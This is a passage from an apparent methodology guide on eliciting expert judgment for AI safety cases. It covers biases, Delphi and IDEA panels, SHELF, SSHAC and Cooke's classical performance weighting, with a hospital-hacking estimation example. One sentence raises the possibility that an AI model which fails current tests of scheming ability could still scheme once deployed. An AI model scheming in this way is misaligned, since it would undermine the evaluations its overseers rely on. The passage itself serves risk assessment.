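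**Anchoring** pulls estimates toward a number the expert has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answers were 25 and 45 percent, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Asking for low and high values before the best guess helps keep experts from anchoring on that guess. Hemming and colleagues' guide also recommends holding back past data until after the first estimates, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts see the full risk model and background information first. Giving experts this information first seems better for AI, since some panelists will not know what the AI model can do, but the briefing should leave out other people's risk estimates. Experts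 can still anchor on their own first estimates. Reef participants typically changed only three of their 13 best guesses after discussion.

**Availability** is the tendency to judge something as likely because it comes to mind easily. Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed several major branches, the share of failures people assigned to "all other problems" rose from about 8 percent to only 14 percent, when it should have risen to 47 percent. Car mechanics also did not adjust enough for the missing branches. Having several people list possible causes separately before anyone estimates should help, though it cannot reveal a cause nobody thinks of.

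**Framing** is the effect of describing the same facts in different ways. In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, 18 percent of people preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when they read survival rates, and 44 percent did when they read the equivalent death rates. Doctors showed the effect too. The experiment measured choices rather than estimates, but an analyst can easily check a panel for a similar effect by asking half the experts how many of 1,000 attacks would succeed and the other half how many would fail. If the two average answers add up to much more or less than 1,000, the wording may be influencing people, although with ten experts the gap could also be chance.

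**Motivated judgment** favors the answer that suits the expert. In a 1997 experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, students took opposite sides of an injury lawsuit and predicted what a judge would award. The plaintiffs predicted about $22,000 more on average than the defendants. When students first listed the weaknesses of their own side's case, the gap fell below $5,000. Panelists can likewise write down the best reasons why their estimate might be wrong, though this may work less well for someone who has defended a position in public for years.

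Discussion can correct some of these errors, but it brings group pressures of its own.

### Seed questions

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) recommends seed questions that draw on the same knowledge as the target question and have a similar format. An expert should be able to reason toward an answer but not guess it easily. Questions about the future are better than questions about the past, because nobody can have seen the answer. At least two people who know the field should check that the questions are fair.

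EFSA wants at least ten seed questions for each subfield, since a few lucky answers can make a poor judge look good. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) compares a perfectly calibrated expert with one whose 90 percent ranges contain only 60 percent of the answers. The overconfident expert has a 24 percent chance of getting the better calibration score with five seed questions, and a 14 percent chance with ten.

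Ten good seeds are hard to find for AI. Few serious harms have occurred and been measured, and those that have may involve models that are already obsolete. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, solved about 60 percent. An expert whose knowledge was a year old could have failed a seed on this through no lack of judgment. Companies also keep many of the relevant outcomes to themselves, such as how often attackers get around a safeguard. Consider three candidates for the hospital panel:

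- *What percentage of a named set of hacking exercises will the developer's next model solve?* The answer arrives soon and is easy to check. But the question rewards people who follow AI benchmarks, and a hospital defender could do badly on it while knowing far more about real attacks. Anyone at the developer may already know the answer.
- *In an unpublished trial on a copy of a hospital network, how many of 20 teams using the previous model gained control within five days?* This is the closest to the target. Such trials are rare, however, so one trial might have to supply several seeds, and an unusual feature of it would affect them all. The developer could also choose which trials to offer.
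- *How many hacking incidents will US hospitals report to the government next quarter?* The answer is public and outside the developer's control, but an expert could do well by copying last quarter's figure, and the count does not show what AI contributed. Reporting rules can also change. In the reef study, one question never got an answer because the authorities changed how they recorded stranded turtles.

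A mixture of all three kinds would be better than ten of any one kind. Even then, good scores would show mainly that an expert can judge familiar quantities and admit uncertainty. The analyst has to argue separately that this skill carries over to a new model.

### Was the panel fairly prepared?

An assessor can check the preparation by asking for the invitation list, the drafts of the questions and the briefing papers, and looking for the following:

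- Each target question states an event, a population, a period and a condition, and somebody could in principle observe the answer.
- The decision-maker set the threshold for "meaningful" or "acceptable" before seeing any estimates.
- People outside the panel tested the wording, and the developer kept a record of what they changed.
- If the analyst split a question, the parts state what each one assumes, and the panel also answered the whole.
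- The panel covers every kind of knowledge the question needs and includes people who disagree with the developer.
- The record shows how the developer found the experts, who refused, and what interests the others declared.
- All panelists received the same briefing, and it did not suggest an answer.
- The experts practiced the answer format and can explain what their 5 and 95 percent figures mean.
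- There are at least ten seed questions for each subfield, from several sources, and no panelist had access to the answers.
- The analyst wrote down why each seed is relevant to the target before seeing how anyone scored.

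## Running a Delphi study or a facilitated panel

Once the questions are written and the experts chosen, the analyst has to decide how much the experts may influence each other. If they never communicate, nobody can correct a colleague who has misread a question. But *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists dominant people, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform as problems with meetings, and adds that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know.

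The Delphi method lets experts exchange views without meeting. They give anonymous estimates in repeated rounds, with feedback on the group's answers between rounds.

### From bomb counts to a standard procedure

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early experiment in which seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. The experts agreed more at the end, but their estimates have never been tested.

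A Delphi study today usually goes like this:

1. Each expert answers the questions alone and writes down their reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons, all without names.
3. Each expert reads this and answers again, either changing the estimate or keeping it.
4. The facilitator repeats the feedback and revision until a stopping rule applies, then takes the median or average of the final answers as the group's estimate.

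Practice differs on who has to give reasons. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), Helmer asked only experts whose answers fell outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everyone, since people can reach similar numbers by different routes. This is also fairer, because if only outliers have to explain their answers, experts can avoid the extra work by moving toward the middle.

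Rowe and Wright recommend stopping when the experts' answers are stable, which usually takes about three rounds. Experts can still disagree at that point, and Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus. A developer might decide to stop after round three, or after round two if no expert has changed an estimate by more than a tenth. It should write this rule down before round one, because otherwise it could stop when it likes the answer.

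### How a panel can converge on the wrong number

For the hospital question, the five panelists estimate how many of 1,000 attempts to take over a hospital network would succeed with the new model's help. Suppose the true answer is 200, but none of them knows it.

| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 | Closer to 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | Yes |
| B | 60 | 80 | Yes |
| C | 100 | 100 | No change |
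| D | 220 | 90 | No |
| E | 400 | 150 | Yes |
| Median | 100 | 90 | No |
| Highest minus lowest | 360 | 80 | |

After round one, the facilitator reports a median of 100. Expert A has written a persuasive comment about a published exercise in which few teams got far. Expert D has seen intruders do much better at two real hospitals, but a confidentiality agreement prevents D from describing those cases. D reads A's comment, sees that most of the panel gave lower numbers, and lowers the estimate to 90.

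The range shrank to less than a quarter of its earlier width and no longer contains the true value. The median moved further from it, even though three of the five experts improved and the average individual error fell from 124 to 102. The mean worsened even more, falling from 164 to 98.

D caused the damage by crossing the median. Dalkey points out that if people move toward the median without crossing it, the median stays the same, however closely they come to agree. Convergence alone therefore cannot improve the median, so it can improve only if someone crosses it, preferably because they have learned something.

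### The record on accuracy

In 1968, Dalkey's team at RAND tested the Delphi method on students, with questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Accuracy improved slightly overall between the first and second rounds, with the group's median becoming more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51, and staying the same on 80. How far students moved their answers depended much more on their distance from the median than from the truth, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged more than the improvement in accuracy justified.

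Dalkey also found that passing on reasons did not help, but Rowe and Wright later got a different result. In their experiment, people who received reasons changed their estimates less often than people who saw only averages, but when they did change, they tended to move toward the truth. Dalkey's students probably had few useful reasons to give for their estimates about telephones in Africa, so Rowe and Wright's result seems the better guide for experts.

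Rowe and Wright also reviewed earlier comparisons. Delphi beat a simple average of independent estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. But only five of the 12 wins over simple averaging involved a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. The counts also don't show how large the wins were, and many of the studies tested simplified versions of the method on students.

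#### Sackman's attack

RAND invented Delphi and also published the harshest criticism of it, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 studies and concluded that companies and governments should stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it scientifically.

Sackman's main charge is that Delphi consensus is "specious", because panelists who have seen the median have in effect seen the "correct" answer. Sackman compares this with a 1936 experiment in which Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room with a point of light that seemed to drift but was actually still. When they judged the movement alone, people gave very different figures. When they heard each other's answers, they soon converged on a common figure.

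A 1938 study by McGregor found something similar. McGregor asked 246 people to predict the US Communist Party's membership for the following year. With no information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor later gave the same people past figures that were five times too high, and the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000, although the party had about 35,000 members.

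Sackman also doubted that panelists thought very hard. As a panelist in one study, Sackman answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and told the organizer that such answers deserved no confidence.

These are good reasons to distrust agreement, but they do not show that Delphi medians are worse than the alternatives. Sackman himself admitted that the case against most applications was "suggested, but not proven". Few people took the advice. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes Delphi as a gold standard in several disciplines, most notably medicine, and group consensus as a form of evidence. Sackman's objection to treating consensus as evidence still stands.

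#### Newer comparisons

*Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods when 227 people estimated percentages for ten factual questions. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and was more accurate on two. But the participants did not know different parts of the answer, so they had little to teach each other. A panel of hospital defenders and AI testers has more to gain from exchanging what they know.

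Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found that group size affected how likely people were to change their minds, but not how much doing so improved their judgments.

A developer can expect Delphi to do a little better than a plain average of the experts' answers and at least as well as a meeting. It also leaves a written record, which a meeting may not. But the analyst should not treat the narrower spread of answers in the last round as a reason for extra confidence. Even in the first round, the spread of best guesses can understate the experts' uncertainty. When Dalkey asked students for ranges as well as best guesses, the combined ranges were on average three times as wide as the spread of the guesses. The analyst should therefore collect each expert's own range and report the first-round answers beside the last.

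### Why shared sources make agreement cheap

Suppose that five experts start out undecided about a claim. Each then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so each becomes 80 percent confident. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, the odds in favor of the claim multiply:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1

Somebody who knew all five pieces of evidence should be 99.9 percent sure. If the experts have all read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the right answer is 80 percent.

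If five experts each estimate 80 percent, their average is 80 percent whether they drew on diverse sources or all read the same report. *Tell Me Why* (2025) cites research showing that a plain average is underconfident when the sources are diverse, and that analysts should then push it toward 0 or 1. Doing so would be a mistake if the experts had all read the same report. The analyst can only find out by asking them what they relied on.

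Experts' errors are often strongly correlated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a 2017 analysis in which 93 percent of the elicitation studies tested had correlations of 0.67 or more between experts. The formula for averaging correlated errors implies that, at 0.67, the average of ten experts' estimates has a typical error only 16 percent smaller than one expert's. The problem may be worse in frontier AI than in most fields, because many of its experts read the same few company reports and evaluations.

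In round one, each expert should list the sources that mattered most to their answer. If eight of ten lists lead back to one company's test results, the analyst should say so next to the median, and an assessor should read those results.

### IDEA: discuss, then answer alone

The reef forecasters whose ranges became better calibrated after discussion used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first investigates the question and gives a private estimate. The facilitator shows everyone the anonymous estimates, and the experts discuss them openly in a meeting, on a call or by email. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, weighting the experts equally or by their tested performance.

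The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and clear up misunderstandings. The experts don't have to agree, and because their final answers are private, they can hear out a senior colleague and then answer differently. The colleague still has some influence, because everyone knows who said what in the discussion.

IDEA fits a panel with a dozen or more numerical questions and experts who can each spare several hours over a few weeks. Delphi is better if the experts cannot speak freely in front of each other, for example because some work for competitors or for each other.

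### SHELF: what would an impartial observer believe?

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) aims to produce a single probability distribution that the group itself constructs. After training, the experts declare their interests and review the evidence. Each then privately gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers. The group compares the curves and discusses why they differ.

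Experts' own beliefs may never converge, so the facilitator asks them what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence. An expert who still thinks the answer is 300 can accept that such an observer would take a colleague's 80 seriously. Finally, the facilitator explains what the agreed curve implies, such as "you are saying there is a one in ten chance of more than 250", and the group adjusts the curve if that sounds wrong.

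Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with two mathematical ways of combining answers, equal weights and performance weights. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions whose answers the researchers knew. SHELF did best on two of three scoring rules and second best on the third.

It was a small test, and SHELF had an advantage because the experts had already answered the same questions privately. The SHELF session gave them a second look, while the mathematical methods used only their first answers. Still, the session showed that discussion can clear up confusion that averaging would leave in the result. One expert's answers were far from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number per 100,000 people instead of a percentage. The gap narrowed once the three experts talked, which suggests that the unfamiliar scale had caused much of the disagreement.

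The SHELF curves also tended to be narrower than the averaged ones. Williams and colleagues could not tell whether the group knew more or had become overconfident. Because the impartial observer is imaginary, the loudest expert may end up deciding what that observer would believe. The private first-round curves should stay in the record for this reason.

SHELF suits a safety case that depends on one or two quantities, when a small group can meet for a day with a facilitator who can stop senior experts from dominating the discussion.

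### SSHAC: a panel with reviewers in the room

The two American earthquake studies that got different results from essentially the same data led to a more elaborate method. In the Livermore study, one expert's model of ground shaking dominated the average at many sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the power industry's research institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which reported in 1997.

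SSHAC therefore does not automatically average the experts' answers. A study has to represent the "center, body, and range" of the views that informed specialists could defend, which means the best estimate, the mainstream around it, and the less likely views that the evidence still allows. A study can do this at four levels:

| Level | How the study works |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team reviews the literature and builds the distribution from its own knowledge |
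| 2 | The team also contacts outside researchers to ask about their data and models |
| 3 | The team brings these researchers to workshops, where they present and debate in front of it |
| 4 | Several evaluators each form their own distribution after the workshops, and a facilitator combines them |

Higher levels cost more, and a Level 3 or 4 study can take years. The higher levels make it harder to overlook a serious view but do not guarantee a more accurate answer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the US regulator asked nuclear plants in the western states to redo their earthquake studies at Level 3.

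#### Separate roles

Everyone in a SSHAC study has to know which job they are doing:

- Resource experts present data they know well, without arguing for an interpretation.
- Proponents argue for a particular model.
- Evaluators weigh all the models impartially, including any they invented.
- Integrators build the final distribution and take responsibility for it.

A geologist may argue for their own theory in the morning and evaluate it in the afternoon, but must say when the role changes. In an ordinary panel, people do both at once, so the analyst cannot tell whether a high number is a considered estimate or an attempt to persuade. No one can switch roles perfectly, so the evaluators should include people with no theory of their own to defend.

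#### Peer review while the work is going on

Level 3 and 4 studies also need a participatory peer review panel. Its members attend the workshops, read the drafts, and comment on the science and the procedure. The study team must respond to their comments, and at the end the reviewers write a letter stating whether they are satisfied with the work.

These reviewers are close to being independent safety assessors for the elicitation. If they attend the first workshop, they can point out that the panel leaves out a whole school of thought while the team can still invite someone from it. An assessor who sees only the final report may notice the omission, but only after the panel has finished and the money is spent.

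Reviewers lose some independence this way, because after two years of workshops they may find it hard to condemn a study that took much of their advice. Froome's rule for defense assessors helps here too. Reviewers can object that a model is missing or a weight lacks support, but they should not propose the weight themselves. Someone other than these reviewers should assess the whole safety case.

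SSHAC is the best fit when experts disagree about how the world works, not just about a number. One such question is whether an AI model that fails today's tests of scheming ability could still scheme in deployment. Few developers would spend years on a SSHAC study, but they could adopt its separate roles immediately and have two outside reviewers watch the panel from its first session.

### Signs of a badly run panel

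Dropouts can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. If experts D and E had left the hospital panel after round one, the median would have fallen from 100 to 60. Rowe and Wright note that people who leave may be the worst panelists, or just the busiest. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes a worse possibility, in which organizers ignore disagreements, discouraged dissenters drop out, and the rest form an artificial consensus. An assessor should ask for the first-round answers of everyone who left and recalculate the final result with those answers included.

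A facilitator can also steer the panel's estimates through the summaries. Sackman notes that Sherif could shift people's estimates just by suggesting that they were too low, and a developer's employee who chooses which comments to pass on has much the same power. An assessor can check for this by comparing the original comments with the summary the panel received. If six experts gave reasons for a high estimate and the summary includes only one of those reasons, the later rounds are worth little.

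Signs of forced consensus include a facilitator running five rounds after planning three, or the last holdout changing an estimate without giving a new reason. Sackman thought that even die-hards would give in to spare everyone another tedious round. The record should show who changed their estimate in each round and what they said about it, and the invitation should tell experts that they may keep their original estimates.

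Minority reasons are easily lost when a panel's judgments are summarized as a median. Suppose seven of the eight people on the shutdown panel think staff would act promptly, but the eighth says the night shift doesn't have the password. This objection would barely affect the median, but the developer should record the missing password as a defeater in the safety case and check whether the night shift has it, whatever the other seven think.

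## Weighting experts by tested performance: Cooke's classical model

Once a panel has given its final answers, the analyst has to combine them into one distribution. The simplest rule gives every expert the same weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against the known answers. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) describes the full procedure.

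### Scoring calibration

Each expert's 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles for a seed question divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answer falls into these bins with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, so with 20 seed questions the expected numbers of true answers in the bins are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

The analyst counts how many true answers actually fell into each bin and measures the mismatch:

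*T* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

Here *N* is the number of seeds, *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the shares of the true answers that fell into each bin, *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty bin adds nothing to *T*. *T* is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. It also grows with *N*, because a mismatch over 40 questions is less likely to arise by chance than the same mismatch over 20.

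The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance:

*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ *T*)

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which is roughly how *T* varies for a calibrated expert. It has three because the four shares must add up to one, so any three of them fix the fourth. The formula assumes that the true answers land in the bins independently, and it is only approximate when there are few seeds.

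Suppose three experts answer 20 seeds. Call them Wide, Medium and Narrow, after the ranges they give.

- Wide's counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, exactly as expected, so *T* is 0 and the score is 1.
- Medium's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2. *T* is about 1.78 and the score about 0.62, so a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 62 percent of the time. Four misses instead of two are hardly evidence against Medium.
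- Narrow's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90 percent of them. *T* is about 20.4 and the score about 0.00014. A calibrated expert would do this badly about once in 7,000 tries.

The score also reflects faults other than overconfidence. An expert with counts of 1, 4, 14 and 1 has the right number of misses, but most of the true answers lie above the expert's median, so the estimates run low and the score is about 0.12. An expert who gives very wide ranges to avoid misses might get 0, 10, 10 and 0, which scores about 0.24.

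### Scoring information

A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of sun every morning can be well calibrated without distinguishing sunny days from cloudy ones. The classical model therefore has a second score, which rewards experts for concentrating their probability on a narrow range of values.

For each seed, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10 percent of its length at each end. The information score compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over this whole range:

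*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

Here *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the bins' shares of the range's length. If the range runs from 0 to 500 and an expert answers 20, 80 and 300, the bins are 20, 60, 220 and 200 long, so their shares are 0.04, 0.12, 0.44 and 0.40, and the score is about 0.51. An expert who answered 60, 80 and 110 would score about 1.8. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seeds.

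The true answer affects an expert's information score only by helping to set the range, so experts can raise the score as much as they like by giving narrower answers. The range also depends on the other panelists' answers, so information scores from different studies are not comparable.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off α:

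*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst then divides each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to one. With no cut-off, and with assumed information scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, the three experts come out like this:

| Expert | Bin counts | *T* | *C* | *I* | *C* × *I* | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.78 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
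| Narrow | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.00014 | 2.0 | 0.00028 | 0.0002 |

Narrow's information score is four times Wide's, but Narrow's calibration score is about 7,000 times lower. Cooke chose the two scores so that calibration would vary far more than information. Halving all of an expert's ranges adds only about 0.6 to the information score, while the extra misses can divide the calibration score by a thousand. Experts therefore can't gain much weight by being overconfident. Information matters mainly between experts with similar calibration, which is why Medium gets more weight than Wide.

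The panel's answer to a target question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Suppose the question is whether more than 100 of 1,000 attacks would succeed. Wide thinks there is a 40 percent chance, Medium 20 percent and Narrow 2 percent. The performance-weighted answer is 29 percent, and the equal-weighted answer is 21 percent. If the safety case needs this chance to be below 25 percent, the claim holds with equal weights but not with performance weights.

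#### The cut-off

Cooke wanted a score that experts maximize in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The proof requires a cut-off but does not determine its value, so the analyst tries different values. Each one produces a different pool. The analyst scores each pool on the seeds as if it were another expert and chooses the one with the highest *C* × *I*. In the example, any cut-off between 0.00014 and 0.62 removes Narrow, and any higher cut-off leaves only Wide.

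In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) credits this solution to Simon French and mentions that some practitioners prefer a cut-off low enough to keep every expert. The optimized version often gives zero weight to experts with good scores. Cooke says this is not a rejection of them, since a smaller group already captures what they contributed. That may be hard to explain to a decision-maker who thought the result reflected every expert's answer.

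A common variant, called item weights, uses an expert's information score for each question instead of their average score across questions. An expert who knows little about one question can then give a wide range and lose weight only on that question.

#### Averaging distributions, not quantiles

Averaging the experts' quantiles is a common mistake. Suppose one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's, though both consider values in it very unlikely. Averaging the distributions gives a wide range that covers both views.

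The mistake can also make a best guess less accurate. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533. The medians of the pooled distributions were quite close to 200 with either equal or performance weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found the same pattern over 570 predictions. The error from averaging medians was 1.46 times that of the equal-weighted pool's median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions. Performance weighting added less, and this comparison probably overstates its benefit because the weights were set using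 the same seed questions.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights make sense only because some experts are much better calibrated than others. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi's *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), only 133 of 516 experts had a calibration score of at least 0.05, a level that a calibrated expert falls below about one time in twenty. Yet most panels had one or two experts who reached it. The best score on a panel was generally at least 10,000 times the worst.

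Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to child health insurance. They first compared performance weights with equal weights. Performance weights had the higher combined score, *C* × *I*, in all but one study, but this is a weak test because they were scored on the same seeds used to set them.

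Cross-validation is the fairer test. The analyst sets the weights with 80 percent of the seeds and scores both pools on the other 20 percent. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose the eight, and the analyst averages the scores over all of them. The performance-weighted pool scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of its scoring better in at least 26 would be about one in a thousand.

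The advantage of performance weights was much smaller on unseen questions. Their combined score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights on the original seeds, but only 1.4 times in cross-validation. Results on the original seeds were also a poor guide to cross-validation results in individual studies. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the original seeds but lower in cross-validation, regardless of how many seeds were used to set the weights. In the one study where they scored lower on the original seeds, they scored higher in cross-validation.

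The later analysis by Cooke and colleagues adds 16 studies, for a total of 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them. But the average calibration score on unseen questions was lower with performance weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weights did better overall because of their information scores, which Colson and Cooke found to be about twice those of equal weights. Doubling the information score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the 90 percent range.

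So performance weights give a much narrower answer with slightly worse calibration. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use, and in a safety case a range that is wrongly narrow does more harm than one that is too wide. The test is also poor at detecting bad calibration. In a study with ten seed questions, each comparison scores the pools on only two of them. A pool whose ranges contain both true values, with both on the same side of the median, scores about 0.36, and a pool that misses one of the two still scores about 0.19. Averaging over many splits and studies helps, but a moderate loss of calibration could be hard to see in this data.

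Cross-validation is also stronger evidence for the method than for any particular set of weights. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seeds, which gave 560 ways to choose the 13 seeds that set the weights. Eight experts received weight under at least one choice, and seven of those eight received all of it under some choices and none under others. A developer who reports that the answer comes mostly from one expert should therefore report who would have replaced that expert if one or two seeds had been different.

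### Clemen's objections and the replies

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to be honest on each question, and how the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. Clemen's second question started the research on cross-validation.

#### Honesty on each question

The calibration score is computed from all the seeds together, so the incentive to be honest applies to the whole set and not to every answer in it. An expert might therefore gain by giving a bad answer on purpose. The cautious expert with counts of 0, 10, 10 and 0 scores 0.24. If this expert had given one absurdly high range and one absurdly low one, the counts could have been 1, 9, 9 and 1, for a perfect score, even though two of the answers would be useless. Few experts could benefit from this trick, since most give ranges that are already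 too narrow.

Critics prefer to score each answer separately and add up the results. Cooke objects that such rules can reward bad calibration. In his example, two people each forecast rain on 1,000 days, using ten probability levels from 5 to 95 percent 100 times each. At every level, it rains on exactly the share of days the first forecaster stated. The second forecaster sees no rain on days rated below 50 percent and rain on every day rated above. The quadratic score, a standard rule of this kind, gives the second forecaster the higher score, 0.835 against 0.665.

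The example is less damaging than Cooke suggests. Anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster, who is never on the wrong side of 50 percent. But a safety case uses the stated probability itself, and when the second forecaster says 45 percent, it never rains. Cooke is therefore right to put calibration first for safety cases, although an analyst who noticed the pattern could correct the second forecaster's numbers.

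#### Leaving out one seed at a time

Clemen tested the method by removing one seed question, setting the weights from the rest, using them to predict the missing answer, and repeating this for every seed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

Cooke replied that this test is biased, because removing a seed raises the weight of experts who got that seed wrong, just before the pool has to predict it. Cooke later illustrated the problem with a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80 percent chance and the other 20 percent. The experts are weighted by how well they fit the tosses, so they count equally and the pool gives heads a 50 percent chance. If one tail is removed, the first expert fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second. The pool then gives heads a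 chance of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent, so only 32 percent is left for the tail it has to predict. Likewise, when a head is removed, the pool gives it only a 32 percent chance. Over ten tosses, the test makes the pool look about a hundred times worse than it is.

The bias is real, though two evenly matched and equally bad experts are an extreme case. The case also shows how strongly a single seed can move the weights, which is a fair criticism of the method itself. Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each and used each half of the seeds to predict the other half. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, though these are not fully independent because the two from each study involve the same experts.

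Other tests had mixed results. Lin and Cheng (2009) applied Clemen's approach to 40 studies and found no significant difference, but Cooke points out that some of their figures differ greatly from those in the original studies. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke reused the 2014 code and report that it had contained errors, since corrected, that affected a few cases.

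| Analysis | Studies | How it tested the weights | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | One seed left out at a time | Won 9 |
| Cooke, reply to Clemen | 13 | Each half predicts the other | Won 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Lin and Cheng | 40 | One seed left out at a time | No significant difference |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible split | Won 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 80 percent of seeds predict the rest | Won 26 |
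| Cooke and colleagues | 49, including those 33 | 80 percent of seeds predict the rest | Won 42 |

The larger analyses favor performance weights, but Cooke took part in three of the four favorable ones, and all four measure success by the same combined score that sets the weights. Other evidence is less clear. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) tested a different form of performance weighting on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States. For human forecasts of deaths, performance weights did worse than equal weights under one rule for filling in missing forecasts and better under another. For cases, the weights made little difference.

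#### Skill or luck

Another objection is that the best expert on a panel may have scored highest only by chance. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took each of the 49 panels, randomly reassigned the answers to each question among imaginary experts, scored those experts, and repeated the process 1,000 times. Shuffling spreads a poor expert's misses across the whole panel, so if some experts really are better than others, the real panels' scores should differ from the shuffled ones.

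In 20 of the 49 real panels, the average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the panel's shuffled versions. Only two or three would be expected by chance. Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have had no real differences between the experts.

This is good evidence that experts who do well on some seeds tend to do well on the other seeds in the same study. It cannot show that they will do well on the target question, and it may be weaker than it seems if the seeds have something in common.

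### Seeds that share a cause

The chi-squared formula treats 20 seeds as 20 independent tests, but analysts often choose related seeds, such as the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in the same year. If attacks surge worldwide that year, the true answers will land in the top bins together. An expert whose ranges would be right over many years then appears to have failed eight times because of a single surge.

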